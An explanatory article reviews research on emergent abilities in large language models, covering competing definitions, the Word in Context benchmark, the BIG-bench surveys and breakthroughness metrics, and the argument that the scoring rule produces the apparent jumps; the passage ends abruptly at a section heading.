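# Emergent Abilities in Language Models: What Large Studies Found and How They Explain It

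## What counts as an emergent ability

Larger language models usually score better than smaller ones on tests of arithmetic, translation, reading and much else. On some tests, though, every small model does no better than random guessing, and then a larger one does well. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted this jump. The term caught on after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples.

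The idea drew attention outside the field because it suggests that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which would be harder to handle than a gradual improvement. Researchers disagree about what causes these jumps in ability. Some attribute them to the scoring rule, others to chance differences between training runs, the examples in the prompt, or something in the training data.

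### Training and testing a language model

A model's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random. The developer splits a huge body of text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody writes in facts or rules of grammar, so developers find out what the model can do by testing it afterwards.

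The *pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one tenth the loss would be 2.30. Lower is better. As developers add parameters, data and computation, this number falls along a smooth curve that they can predict well in advance, a regularity known as a *scaling law*. That is why an unforeseen jump on a particular test is surprising at all.

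*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training, approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that Wei and colleagues list. DeepMind's Chinchilla has only 70 billion parameters but used more compute, about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, because it was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. *Scale* loosely refers to parameters, data and compute together, and most plots of emergent abilities use compute or parameters on the horizontal axis.

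A model that has only been through this process is called a *base model*. Many developers then apply *instruction tuning*, which trains the model further on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions with their answers. The model then responds better to instructions for tasks it was not trained on.

To test a model, an evaluator gives it a piece of text, the *prompt*, and examines the text it produces next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, established the terms for different kinds of prompt. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only an instruction. A *one-shot* prompt adds one worked example, and a *few-shot* prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. None of these methods changes the model's parameters. Performing a task from such examples is called *in-context learning*. In *fine-tuning*, by contrast, the developer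 changes the parameters by training the model further on thousands of labelled examples of the task.

Every score needs to be compared with a *random baseline*, the score that guessing would earn. This baseline is 50% on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer, 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and close to zero when the model must write out an exact answer.

### Two conditions in one definition

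Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that extrapolating from the smaller models therefore could not have predicted it. On their graphs, performance stays near the random baseline up to some scale and then rises well above it.

The "therefore" is unjustified, because absence in smaller models and the failure of extrapolation are separate conditions, and either can hold without the other. The invented scores below are for four models, each four times the size of the last, on four tasks where guessing scores about zero. An evaluator counts an ability as present at a score of 10% or higher.

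| Task | 1B | 4B | 16B | 64B | Forecast for 64B from the smaller three | Absent in smaller models? | Extrapolation fails? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | yes | yes |
| B | 0.25% | 1% | 4% | 16% | 16% | yes | no |
| C | 30% | 32% | 34% | 70% | 36% | no | yes |
| D | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 60% | no | no |

Only task A meets both conditions. On task B, all three smaller models score below the cut-off, but their scores quadruple at each step, and extending that trend predicts the largest model's 16% exactly. On task C, the largest model scores far above the trend, but the smaller models already had the ability.

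Task B also shows how much the second condition depends on the forecasting method. Someone who fitted a straight line to the same three scores would have expected about 6% and called the result emergent. Any claim that an ability could not have been predicted is therefore relative to a particular method and set of measurements.

CSET similarly objects that the short form of the definition leaves out both suddenness and unpredictability. Professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, which is unsurprising. The stricter definition, which includes both conditions, makes emergent abilities worth studying. It is also close to what Wei and colleagues had in mind, since they put tasks with smooth and predictable improvement in a separate class.

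### Other things people mean by the word

Wei and colleagues trace their definition to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about levels of description in science. Anderson argued that knowing the laws that govern single particles is not enough to predict how large collections of them will behave, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear" (quoted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*). Such properties can appear without a sudden jump. In a standard example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without tracking a single molecule. A jump can also happen without a new level of description, as when a program fails until a programmer adds its last missing loop and then works perfectly. An abrupt curve is therefore, as Berti and colleagues put it, neither necessary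 nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to hold language models to that older standard. They would reserve the word for cases where a simpler mechanism has formed inside the network, one that explains and predicts the behaviour so well that the individual parameters no longer matter to the account. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

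- growth in size produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description;
- the system changes rapidly at some critical point, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation again has its own description;
- the model exploits compressed internal representations;
- it discovers a small "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities;
- what it acquires on one task carries over to different ones.

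Krakauer and colleagues set a higher bar for language models than for water, because training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous body of human writing. Good performance might come from that fitting alone, with no simpler mechanism behind it. The case they accept most plainly is a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images. Its error on new data falls, rises to a peak and falls again, and at that peak the statistical structure of its weights changes in kind. They find the evidence for language models incomplete. One possible example is OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board, though increasing scale played no part in this. They are cautious about this example because later work described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the network relies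 on the representation was weak. Under their definition, a benchmark score cannot show whether an ability is emergent. That requires examining the inside of the network, which nobody has done for most of the abilities reported as emergent.

Some researchers use the term more loosely, for any ability that developers did not explicitly train a model to have. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found this usage and at least three others in the research literature, and they distinguish two readings of it. On the first, the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. They know of no case where anyone has shown this. Many developers keep their data secret, and even for open models there is no established method for tracing an output to the texts behind it. On the second reading, the data contained relevant text but the developers did not know it was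 there. Rogers and Luccioni write that this makes training a language model "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". For example, a chatbot that produces plausible chess moves is not very surprising, given how many game transcripts are online. Neither reading depends on scale, so a small model could have emergent abilities in this sense, and a larger model might have no additional ones.

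An ability can therefore meet one of these definitions and fail the others. The scale-based definition has the practical advantage of requiring only test scores. A benchmark on word meanings shows how well this definition works.

### The Word in Context benchmark

*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) uses pairs of example sentences from dictionaries and similar resources. Each pair shares a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "bed" has different meanings in "the bed of the river" and in a sentence about going to sleep, while "window" has the same meaning in "The expanded window will give us time to catch the thieves" and "a two-hour window of clear weather." Half the answers are yes, so random guessing would score 50%. People working without a dictionary averaged 80%.

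GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the Word in Context test set, about chance, even though Brown and colleagues gave it 32 worked examples and tried a number of different phrasings. They found the model generally weak at tasks that involve comparing two snippets of text. According to Wei and colleagues, Brown's team suspected that the cause was the model's design, which processes text in one direction only, and suggested building a bidirectional model of similar size. Chinchilla also scored at chance, despite using nearly twice GPT-3's compute.

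Google then trained PaLM, a family of three models that kept the one-directional design. In one-shot results reported in *PaLM-E* (2023), a later paper on a robotics model built from them, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 50.6%, the one with 62 billion scored 48.6% and the one with 540 billion scored 63.2%. The smaller of the benchmark's two evaluation sets has 638 questions, and guessing on that many gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so the first two scores are consistent with guessing but the third is too high. The largest PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, eight times the compute of GPT-3.

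Both conditions hold here. The two smaller PaLM models lack the ability, and their scores of 50.6 and 48.6 give no reasonable basis for predicting the third model's 63.2. These results can't show whether the change was sudden, because the third model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the second. Rogers and Luccioni object to claims of sharpness for this reason, and expect that the transition would probably look smooth if models of intermediate sizes were included. They may well be right, but someone with results from only the two smaller models still couldn't have predicted the third model's score.

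### What "absent" means

An ability can be labeled emergent only after a model has succeeded at it. Wei and colleagues class tasks on which no model beats guessing as flat, and call them candidates for future emergence. Going by one-shot scores, Word in Context would have been classed as flat just before PaLM, because GPT-3 and Chinchilla were both at chance. PaLM, a larger model, then beat chance, which moved the task into the emergent class. Flat performance up to today's largest model is therefore weak evidence of how the next one will perform.

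Small models' failures are harder to interpret. An evaluation can show that a model has a capability, but as CSET points out, it generally cannot show that the model lacks one, because a different prompt might have brought it out. GPT-3's official zero-shot score on Word in Context, a yes-or-no test, is 0.00. Ignorance alone cannot explain that score, since random guessing would get about half the answers right. Most likely, the model's output never took the form required for scoring.

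Whether an ability counts as emergent can also depend on the number of examples in the prompt. Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters, almost as many as the largest PaLM, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that it scored 48.6% zero-shot, 51.3% one-shot and 58.5% few-shot. This model therefore lacks the ability by the one-shot standard that put PaLM on the list, but has it by the few-shot standard. Few-shot scores are less reliable evidence for GPT-3, which scored 55.3% on the development questions, the set that researchers use while adjusting their methods, but scored at chance on the test set.

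*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) tested much smaller models. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 53.3% on Word in Context with an ordinary three-example prompt. The paper's method has the model rewrite each item as an open question and answer it, repeats this with several differently worded prompts, and combines the answers statistically, giving less weight to prompts that seem unreliable or redundant. This raised GPT-J's score to 61.0%, about two points below PaLM, which has ninety times as many parameters. However, PaLM was given a single plain prompt and might have improved with the same method. The method also did not help T0, a model with 3 billion parameters, which stayed at about 51%. Still, GPT-J had enough information about word meanings to clearly beat chance, even though its score with the ordinary prompt did not show this.

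BERT-Large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scores 69.6% after fine-tuning on labelled examples, according to Brown and colleagues. That is higher than the largest PaLM's one-shot score. The smaller PaLM models lacked the ability to do this task from a prompt, which is narrower than the ability to tell word meanings apart.

*WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the benchmark's creators, argues that the task never states how fine a distinction of meaning should count. For example, it doesn't specify whether a sports club and the club's governing committee are the same sense of "club". The paper tests instruction-tuned models of roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters on new question sets in the same style. On the set with fine distinctions, adding a list of the candidate senses to the prompt raised the average score from 67.7% to 71.9%. Human annotators then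 reviewed 140 of the models' answers marked wrong on that set and sided with the model in 76. The annotators had already read the model's reasoning, which may have swayed some of them, and the list of senses provides information about the word as well as a standard for the comparison. Still, some of the apparent inability on this kind of test is probably disagreement with the answer key.

Wei and colleagues concede that "near-random" is open to subjective judgement, and two of them classified one large set of tasks by agreement. They also concede that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed. They report 14 tasks on which PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beats chance while two older models with more parameters and more training compute do not. Better data or a better design can evidently lower the scale at which an ability appears.

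*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, deals with this problem by defining emergence relative to a particular sequence of models, distribution of test items and metric. The Word in Context results suggest that the definition should also specify the prompt. Once these conditions are stated, the question has a clear answer. The ability to do Word in Context is emergent within the PaLM family with one-shot prompts and accuracy as the metric, but not across all the models and prompts that researchers have tried, because a model with 6 billion parameters gets 61%.

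## What the first wide surveys found

In 2022, several research groups compared scores across many tasks and model families and found dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. Their estimates of how common this was varied widely, and the model size at which an ability appeared often differed between families.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave an early description of the pattern in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They wrote that pretraining loss falls smoothly as models get larger, while scores on particular tasks may barely change across several model sizes and then rise steeply.

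The clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

Their other two examples are weaker. One is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which random guessing would score about 25%. Small models in DeepMind's Gopher family scored below 30%, and the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%. But the next largest Gopher model has only 7.1 billion parameters, so the rise could have been gradual across the fortyfold gap between them. The other is a set of Google models that write short programs. A hundredfold increase in size, up to 68 billion parameters, improved their results very little, but doubling it again to 138 billion raised the share of working programs from 6% to 13%. These two sizes are close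 together, but the gain is only seven percentage points.

A model can improve suddenly on one task while its loss curve stays smooth, because the loss is an average over every kind of text. If one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to almost zero, the average loss falls by only about 0.000005, too little to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season. The averaging argument explains how a jump could go unnoticed in the loss, but not why it would happen.

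### BIG-bench

Three examples cannot show how common the pattern is. Researchers at Google had already begun a much larger collection in 2020, when they asked other scientists to contribute difficult and varied tasks that would test the limits of language models. The resulting Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, or BIG-bench, has 204 tasks from 450 contributors at 132 institutions, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), which one of those contributors wrote.

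The tasks range from chess to identifying offensive remarks in a mixture of Hindi and English. In one, the model must name the film that a row of emojis describes. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) reports that a simple model described a film about "a man who is a man who is a man", one of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. When the organisers made the task multiple choice, scores rose more gradually with model size.

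The organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models and two families from Google. One Google family, BIG-G, ranges from 2 million to 137 billion parameters. The other is a sparse version, which uses only part of its network for each token, and ranges from 51 million to 46 billion. These sizes are listed in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which used the benchmark's records to forecast scores. The records also include results for PaLM and Gopher. Human experts attempted the tasks too. The models of the time did poorly by comparison, although they improved with size.

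*Artificial Scientific Discovery* recounts that tasks that depend mainly on knowledge or memorised text tended to improve gradually. Sudden improvement was more typical of tasks with several steps, or with brittle scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Quanta Magazine reports that the organisers found such "breakthroughs" on about 5% of the tasks.

### Two measures of a scaling curve

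To find these cases among hundreds of curves, the BIG-bench team devised two measures, *linearity* and *breakthroughness*. Linearity is meant to be high when a score improves reliably with scale, and breakthroughness when a model learns a task only beyond some critical size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates the formulas. Put a family's models in order of size and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Then

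I = ±(highest score − lowest score)

linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

The sign of I is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest score, and negative if it is smaller. The two formulas differ only in that linearity uses the mean of the squared steps and breakthroughness uses the median. One huge step greatly raises the mean, which lowers linearity, but it hardly affects the median, so breakthroughness stays high.

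Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 percentage points. The steps between neighbouring models are 5, 10 and 70, and their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median square is 100 and its root is 10, so breakthroughness is 85 / 10 = 8.5. The mean square is 1,675 and its root is about 41, so linearity is about 85 / 41, or 2.1.

The table below gives both measures for this example and for the four invented tasks, A to D, that illustrated the definition of emergence.

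| Task | Scores, smallest model to largest (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berti example | 5, 10, 20, 90 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| A | 0, 0, 0, 40 | 1.7 | undefined |
| B | 0.25, 1, 4, 16 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| C | 30, 32, 34, 70 | 1.9 | 20 |
| D | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Of the four invented tasks, only Task A meets both conditions for emergence, but the formula cannot score it because the median step is zero. In practice, small models rarely get exactly the same score, but the tiny differences between their scores then affect the result far too much. Scores of 5, 6, 5 and 90 give a breakthroughness of 85, while 5, 5.1, 5 and 90 give 850, even though the jump to 90 is the same size in both cases.

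Task C scores 20, more than twice as high as the Berti example, even though its smallest model already had the ability. This is because neither formula accounts for the random baseline. Both formulas also use the models' sizes only to put them in order, so a step from 7 to 280 billion parameters counts the same as a doubling.

Breakthroughness also depends on the number of models in a family. If the family's score rises by equal steps, its breakthroughness equals the number of steps, which is 3 for four models and 12 for thirteen. A breakthroughness of 8.5 therefore indicates a jump in a family of four, but in a family of thirteen it is lower than equal steps would give. High breakthroughness is a good reason to look at a curve, but not enough to call an ability emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, renamed it the "emergence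 score" when they reanalysed BIG-bench by metric, and also treated it as only suggestive.

### The catalogue of emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities from BIG-bench and from the papers that introduced GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. For each ability, they recorded the smallest model that had it. The table lists a selection.

| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
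| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefiting from a scratchpad in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from chain-of-thought prompts in maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
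| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA is a family of Google models with the same range of sizes as BIG-G. Two of the entries are methods rather than tasks. A *scratchpad* is fine-tuning that teaches a model to write out its intermediate steps, and a *chain-of-thought* prompt gets a model to do this without further training. Wei and colleagues call a method emergent if it helps large models but makes no difference to small ones or harms them. Another example was instruction tuning, which in one experiment lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

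Different abilities appear at different model sizes. The highest threshold in the table is about 28,000 times the lowest in compute. The threshold also depends heavily on the method. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- or five-digit numbers from a prompt, whereas a scratchpad began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters.

The thresholds also depend on how accurate a model must be to count as having an ability. The threshold listed for GPT-3 on three-digit sums is 13 billion parameters, but the model of that size got only 8% of the additions right. If the required accuracy were 10%, the threshold for addition would rise to 175 billion.

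Wei, the catalogue's first author, soon expanded it in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists 67 tasks from BIG-bench, 51 subjects from MMLU, seven other tasks and 12 methods. Many of these entries are not independent. The results for all 51 MMLU subjects come from one exam and one model family, Chinchilla. For 44 of them, the ability emerges in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, while the next largest has 7 billion. Those 44 entries therefore depend on a comparison between the same two models, and anything unusual about the larger one would affect them all.

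Of the list's 118 entries from BIG-bench and MMLU, 92 are for abilities that appear only in the largest model of the family. In these cases, only one point on the curve is clearly above chance, so the shape of the rise is unknown. The ability might improve quickly in larger models, level off immediately, or have grown steadily between the last two sizes.

### How the BIG-bench tasks divide

A list of successes does not show how common emergence is, because it leaves out the tasks that behaved differently. Wei and colleagues therefore also examined the scaling curves of all 210 tasks in their version of BIG-bench and put each in one group.

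| Pattern | Tasks | Share | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% | unit conversion, general knowledge |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% | unscrambling words, detecting irony |
| Emergent only with PaLM | 42 | 20% | understanding fables, naming films from emojis |
| Flat, no model better than guessing | 45 | 21% | sudoku, checkmate in one move |
| Better than guessing but unrelated to scale | 27 | 13% | detecting dark humour, moral permissibility |
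| Worse with scale | 5 | 2% | recommending films |
| Too few examples, incomplete results or other problems | 8 | 4% | medical questions in Russian |

In total, 67 tasks, or 32%, count as emergent, more than six times the BIG-bench team's 5%. PaLM accounts for much of the difference, but even without it the share would be 12%. The rest probably comes from the criteria. The BIG-bench team counted dramatic jumps, while Wei and colleagues counted any task on which performance rose from near chance to well above it.

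The table also conflicts with a common summary of BIG-bench. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that performance improved smoothly and predictably on most tasks. In this classification, only 58 of 210 tasks did so, fewer than were emergent. Many of the remaining tasks did not improve with model size.

The two ways of identifying jumps sometimes classify the same task differently. The BIG-bench team singled out a periodic table task for its high breakthroughness, according to Berti and colleagues, but Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks that improve smoothly. Wei and colleagues also list TruthfulQA as an emergent ability of Gopher in their catalogue, while their BIG-bench classification places it among the tasks on which models beat guessing but size makes no difference.

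Small changes in a task can also move it to another group. Five versions of "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, "modified arithmetic" was emergent, and "multistep arithmetic" was flat. The task called just "arithmetic" fitted none of the main groups because models with 1 billion parameters could already do it. Whether arithmetic is an emergent ability therefore depends on the specific task, even within one benchmark.

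Wei and colleagues used contributors' subject labels to look for kinds of task that are especially likely to be emergent. The five labels with the highest shares of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low shares, which was unexpected because some of the first known examples of emergence were sums. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out either. On MMLU, the jump was largest in the social sciences and humanities and smallest in science and mathematics. The only result that matches an obvious intuition is that eight of the 13 tasks labelled as visual reasoning were flat, since these models handle only text.

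The labels overlap and most cover fewer than twenty tasks, so chance may partly explain even the ranking of the top five. Still, mathematics and logic did not come out well ahead, though they should have if emergence simply reflected difficulty or the number of steps in a problem.

### The same task in different families

Scale alone does not determine when an ability appears, because the threshold can differ between model families. On the BIG-bench task that tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score rose clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA's did so only at 68 billion.

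The discrepancy remains when the models are compared by training compute. LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model and GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model used about the same amount, 2.30 × 10²² and 2.31 × 10²² FLOPs. At that level, GPT-3 had begun to solve these problems, while LaMDA still scored close to zero. The LaMDA model was larger but was trained on less than half as much text, 132 billion tokens against 300 billion. The difference in results may come from the amount of text, the kind of text, or some detail of how the two companies built their models.

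Further examples are the 14 tasks on which PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beats chance but the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models do not. They include understanding metaphors, solving logic grid puzzles, answering questions in Persian and answering reading comprehension questions from the GRE (an American graduate admissions test). The PaLM model used 2.90 × 10²³ FLOPs in training, slightly fewer than GPT-3 and about half as many as LaMDA.

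Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better results could come from its training data, which contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or from differences in design. For instance, PaLM splits numbers into separate digits, which could help with sums but probably not with metaphors. More varied data is a more plausible explanation for the Persian questions.

On three other tasks, including debugging computer programs, even the smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded where all the earlier models had failed. Wei includes all three in the list of 137, but they are odd examples of emergence with scale, because PaLM has no smaller model that fails at them. The models that fail belong to other families, and the largest of those, GPT-3 and LaMDA, have at least 17 times as many parameters as the smallest PaLM, so PaLM must differ from earlier families in some way other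 than size.

### Why the surveys could not isolate a cause

Testing whether size alone produces an ability requires models that differ only in size, with many sizes close together. None of the families in the catalogue met that standard. The table compares the two largest models in each family, using the figures Wei and colleagues list.

| Family | Number of sizes | Two largest sizes (parameters) | Training tokens | Increase in compute |
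| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 and 175 billion | 300 billion for both | 14 times |
| LaMDA | 13 | 69 and 137 billion | 292 and 674 billion | 4.6 times |
| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 and 280 billion | 300 and 325 billion | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 and 70 billion | 199 billion and 1.34 trillion | 66 times |
| PaLM | 3 | 62 and 540 billion | 780 billion for both | 8.7 times |

GPT-3 and PaLM come closest to isolating the effect of model size, since all models within each family were trained on the same number of tokens, but the gaps between their largest models are wide. LaMDA has many more sizes, but its largest model was trained on more than twice as much text as the next one down, so a new ability could come from either the extra parameters or the extra text. Chinchilla's largest model is also much bigger than the next one down and was trained on more text.

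Comparing model families is even harder because their developers used different texts, numbers of tokens and network designs, and kept many of the details private. Wei and colleagues note that nobody had tested each difference between PaLM and the earlier models separately, because retraining such large models repeatedly would cost too much.

The results on the Persian questions show what can be concluded without such an experiment. PaLM failed at 8 billion parameters and succeeded at 62 billion with the same amount of training text, so size made a difference within the family. GPT-3 and LaMDA failed at more than twice that size, so size alone was not enough. Wei and colleagues conclude that the task required both PaLM's training data and a model of 62 billion parameters. The claim about training data goes slightly too far, because PaLM's design was also different and these results cannot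 separate the effects of design and data.

Testing models repeatedly during training gives researchers many more points to compare. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) did this with 74 BIG-bench tasks, giving each model two worked examples. It compared scores with *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, on text held back from training. On six tasks chosen for their breakthrough pattern, performance rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1). Accuracy rose gradually on 12 tasks chosen for their linear pattern.

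Average accuracy across the 74 tasks closely followed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, regardless of the model's size. This suggests that size matters mostly because it helps a model predict text better, although the average could hide exceptions on individual tasks.

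## Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Most of the scores in the surveys came from rules that mark each answer right or wrong. Under such a rule, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero, the same as one that writes nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this explains many of the reported emergent abilities. In their account, the models' outputs improve gradually with scale, and the researcher's choice of metric makes the improvement look like a jump.

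### The argument

For tasks where the model writes out an answer, the argument has five steps.

1. As a model family grows, its loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly. As an illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative.
2. The probability of producing a correct token is p = e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly towards 1.
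3. Exact match gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L.
4. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p), which falls in direct proportion as p rises.
5. The same outputs can therefore appear to jump under exact match while they improve steadily by the count of wrong tokens.

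The table works this out for an answer of five tokens.

| Probability of each correct token (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The first two steps down the table each remove 1.5 wrong tokens, but exact match rises by 3 percentage points in the first and 30 in the second. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty in a short time.

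The rise can look even more abrupt when a test has few questions or a model family has few sizes. With 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 0.03% has about a 97% chance of scoring exactly zero, and a model ten times as accurate would still score zero about three times in four. If a family has no model near p = 0.8, its graph goes straight from 3% to 77%.

Multiple-choice questions need a different version of the argument, because the answer is a single choice. The model earns the point if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so on a question with two options, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The *Brier score* is a continuous alternative. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, so the same rise improves it only from 0.26 to 0.24. The scoring rule therefore explains a jump on one question.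 For the average over a whole test to jump, the probability would have to pass 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why that would happen.

### How strong the premises are

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption in step 3 is false, but defend it on the grounds that the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The predicted score depends on how far the assumption is from the truth. If a model always got either every token right or every token wrong, exact match would equal p, and the second row of the table would show 50% instead of 3%. Real errors probably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

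Under the power law, exact match equals e^(−L × loss), where L is the answer's length in tokens, so a longer answer has the same effect as a higher loss. On a graph with a logarithmic scale of model size, this moves the whole curve to the right without making it steeper. The abruptness comes from converting loss into probability, and it is already there for a one-token answer. Brando Miranda, one of the paper's authors, made this last point in an interview, though he expected longer answers to make the jump worse, whereas in this simple model they only move it to larger models.

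The first premise is the most important. Average loss can change smoothly even when loss on a few rare tokens changes suddenly, so a smooth average does not guarantee smooth loss on the answers to four-digit sums. Researchers have to check the loss on each task separately.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on arithmetic. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two worked examples. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased.

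They then rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the correct one. The models improved gradually by this measure. Next they generated more test questions and found that every model, even the smallest, scored above chance on exact match. Finally, they compared answers of different lengths. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

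These results are good evidence that the smaller models had some ability to do the sums. They are weaker evidence that ability improves smoothly with scale, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next one and no model between those sizes was available. Berti and colleagues add that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that the claimed match between the formula and the data has no error bounds or statistical tests.

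They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph of the results with extra questions. It gives the rise from 0.03% to 3% in the table above more space than the rise from 3% to 77%. Berti and colleagues read the same graph as showing that accuracy on longer answers still went from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model. The logarithmic axis is reasonable for checking whether small models score above zero, which was the purpose of the test, but the later rise is still large for someone who needs correct sums.

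Another objection is that edit distance doesn't measure the size of an arithmetic error. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, while 9699 has three wrong digits but is off by only 25.

Miranda defends partial credit on the grounds that teachers also give some marks to a pupil who forgets to carry a one. In Berti's sum, a pupil who forgets the first carry writes 9714, which also has one wrong digit. Edit distance gives this pupil the same score as the model that wrote 2724, although the pupil has nearly mastered addition and the model may not have. It is therefore a poor measure of arithmetic ability. It can still support the narrower claim that the models' outputs changed gradually, as can any reasonable measure of those outputs.

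### The metrics in BIG-bench

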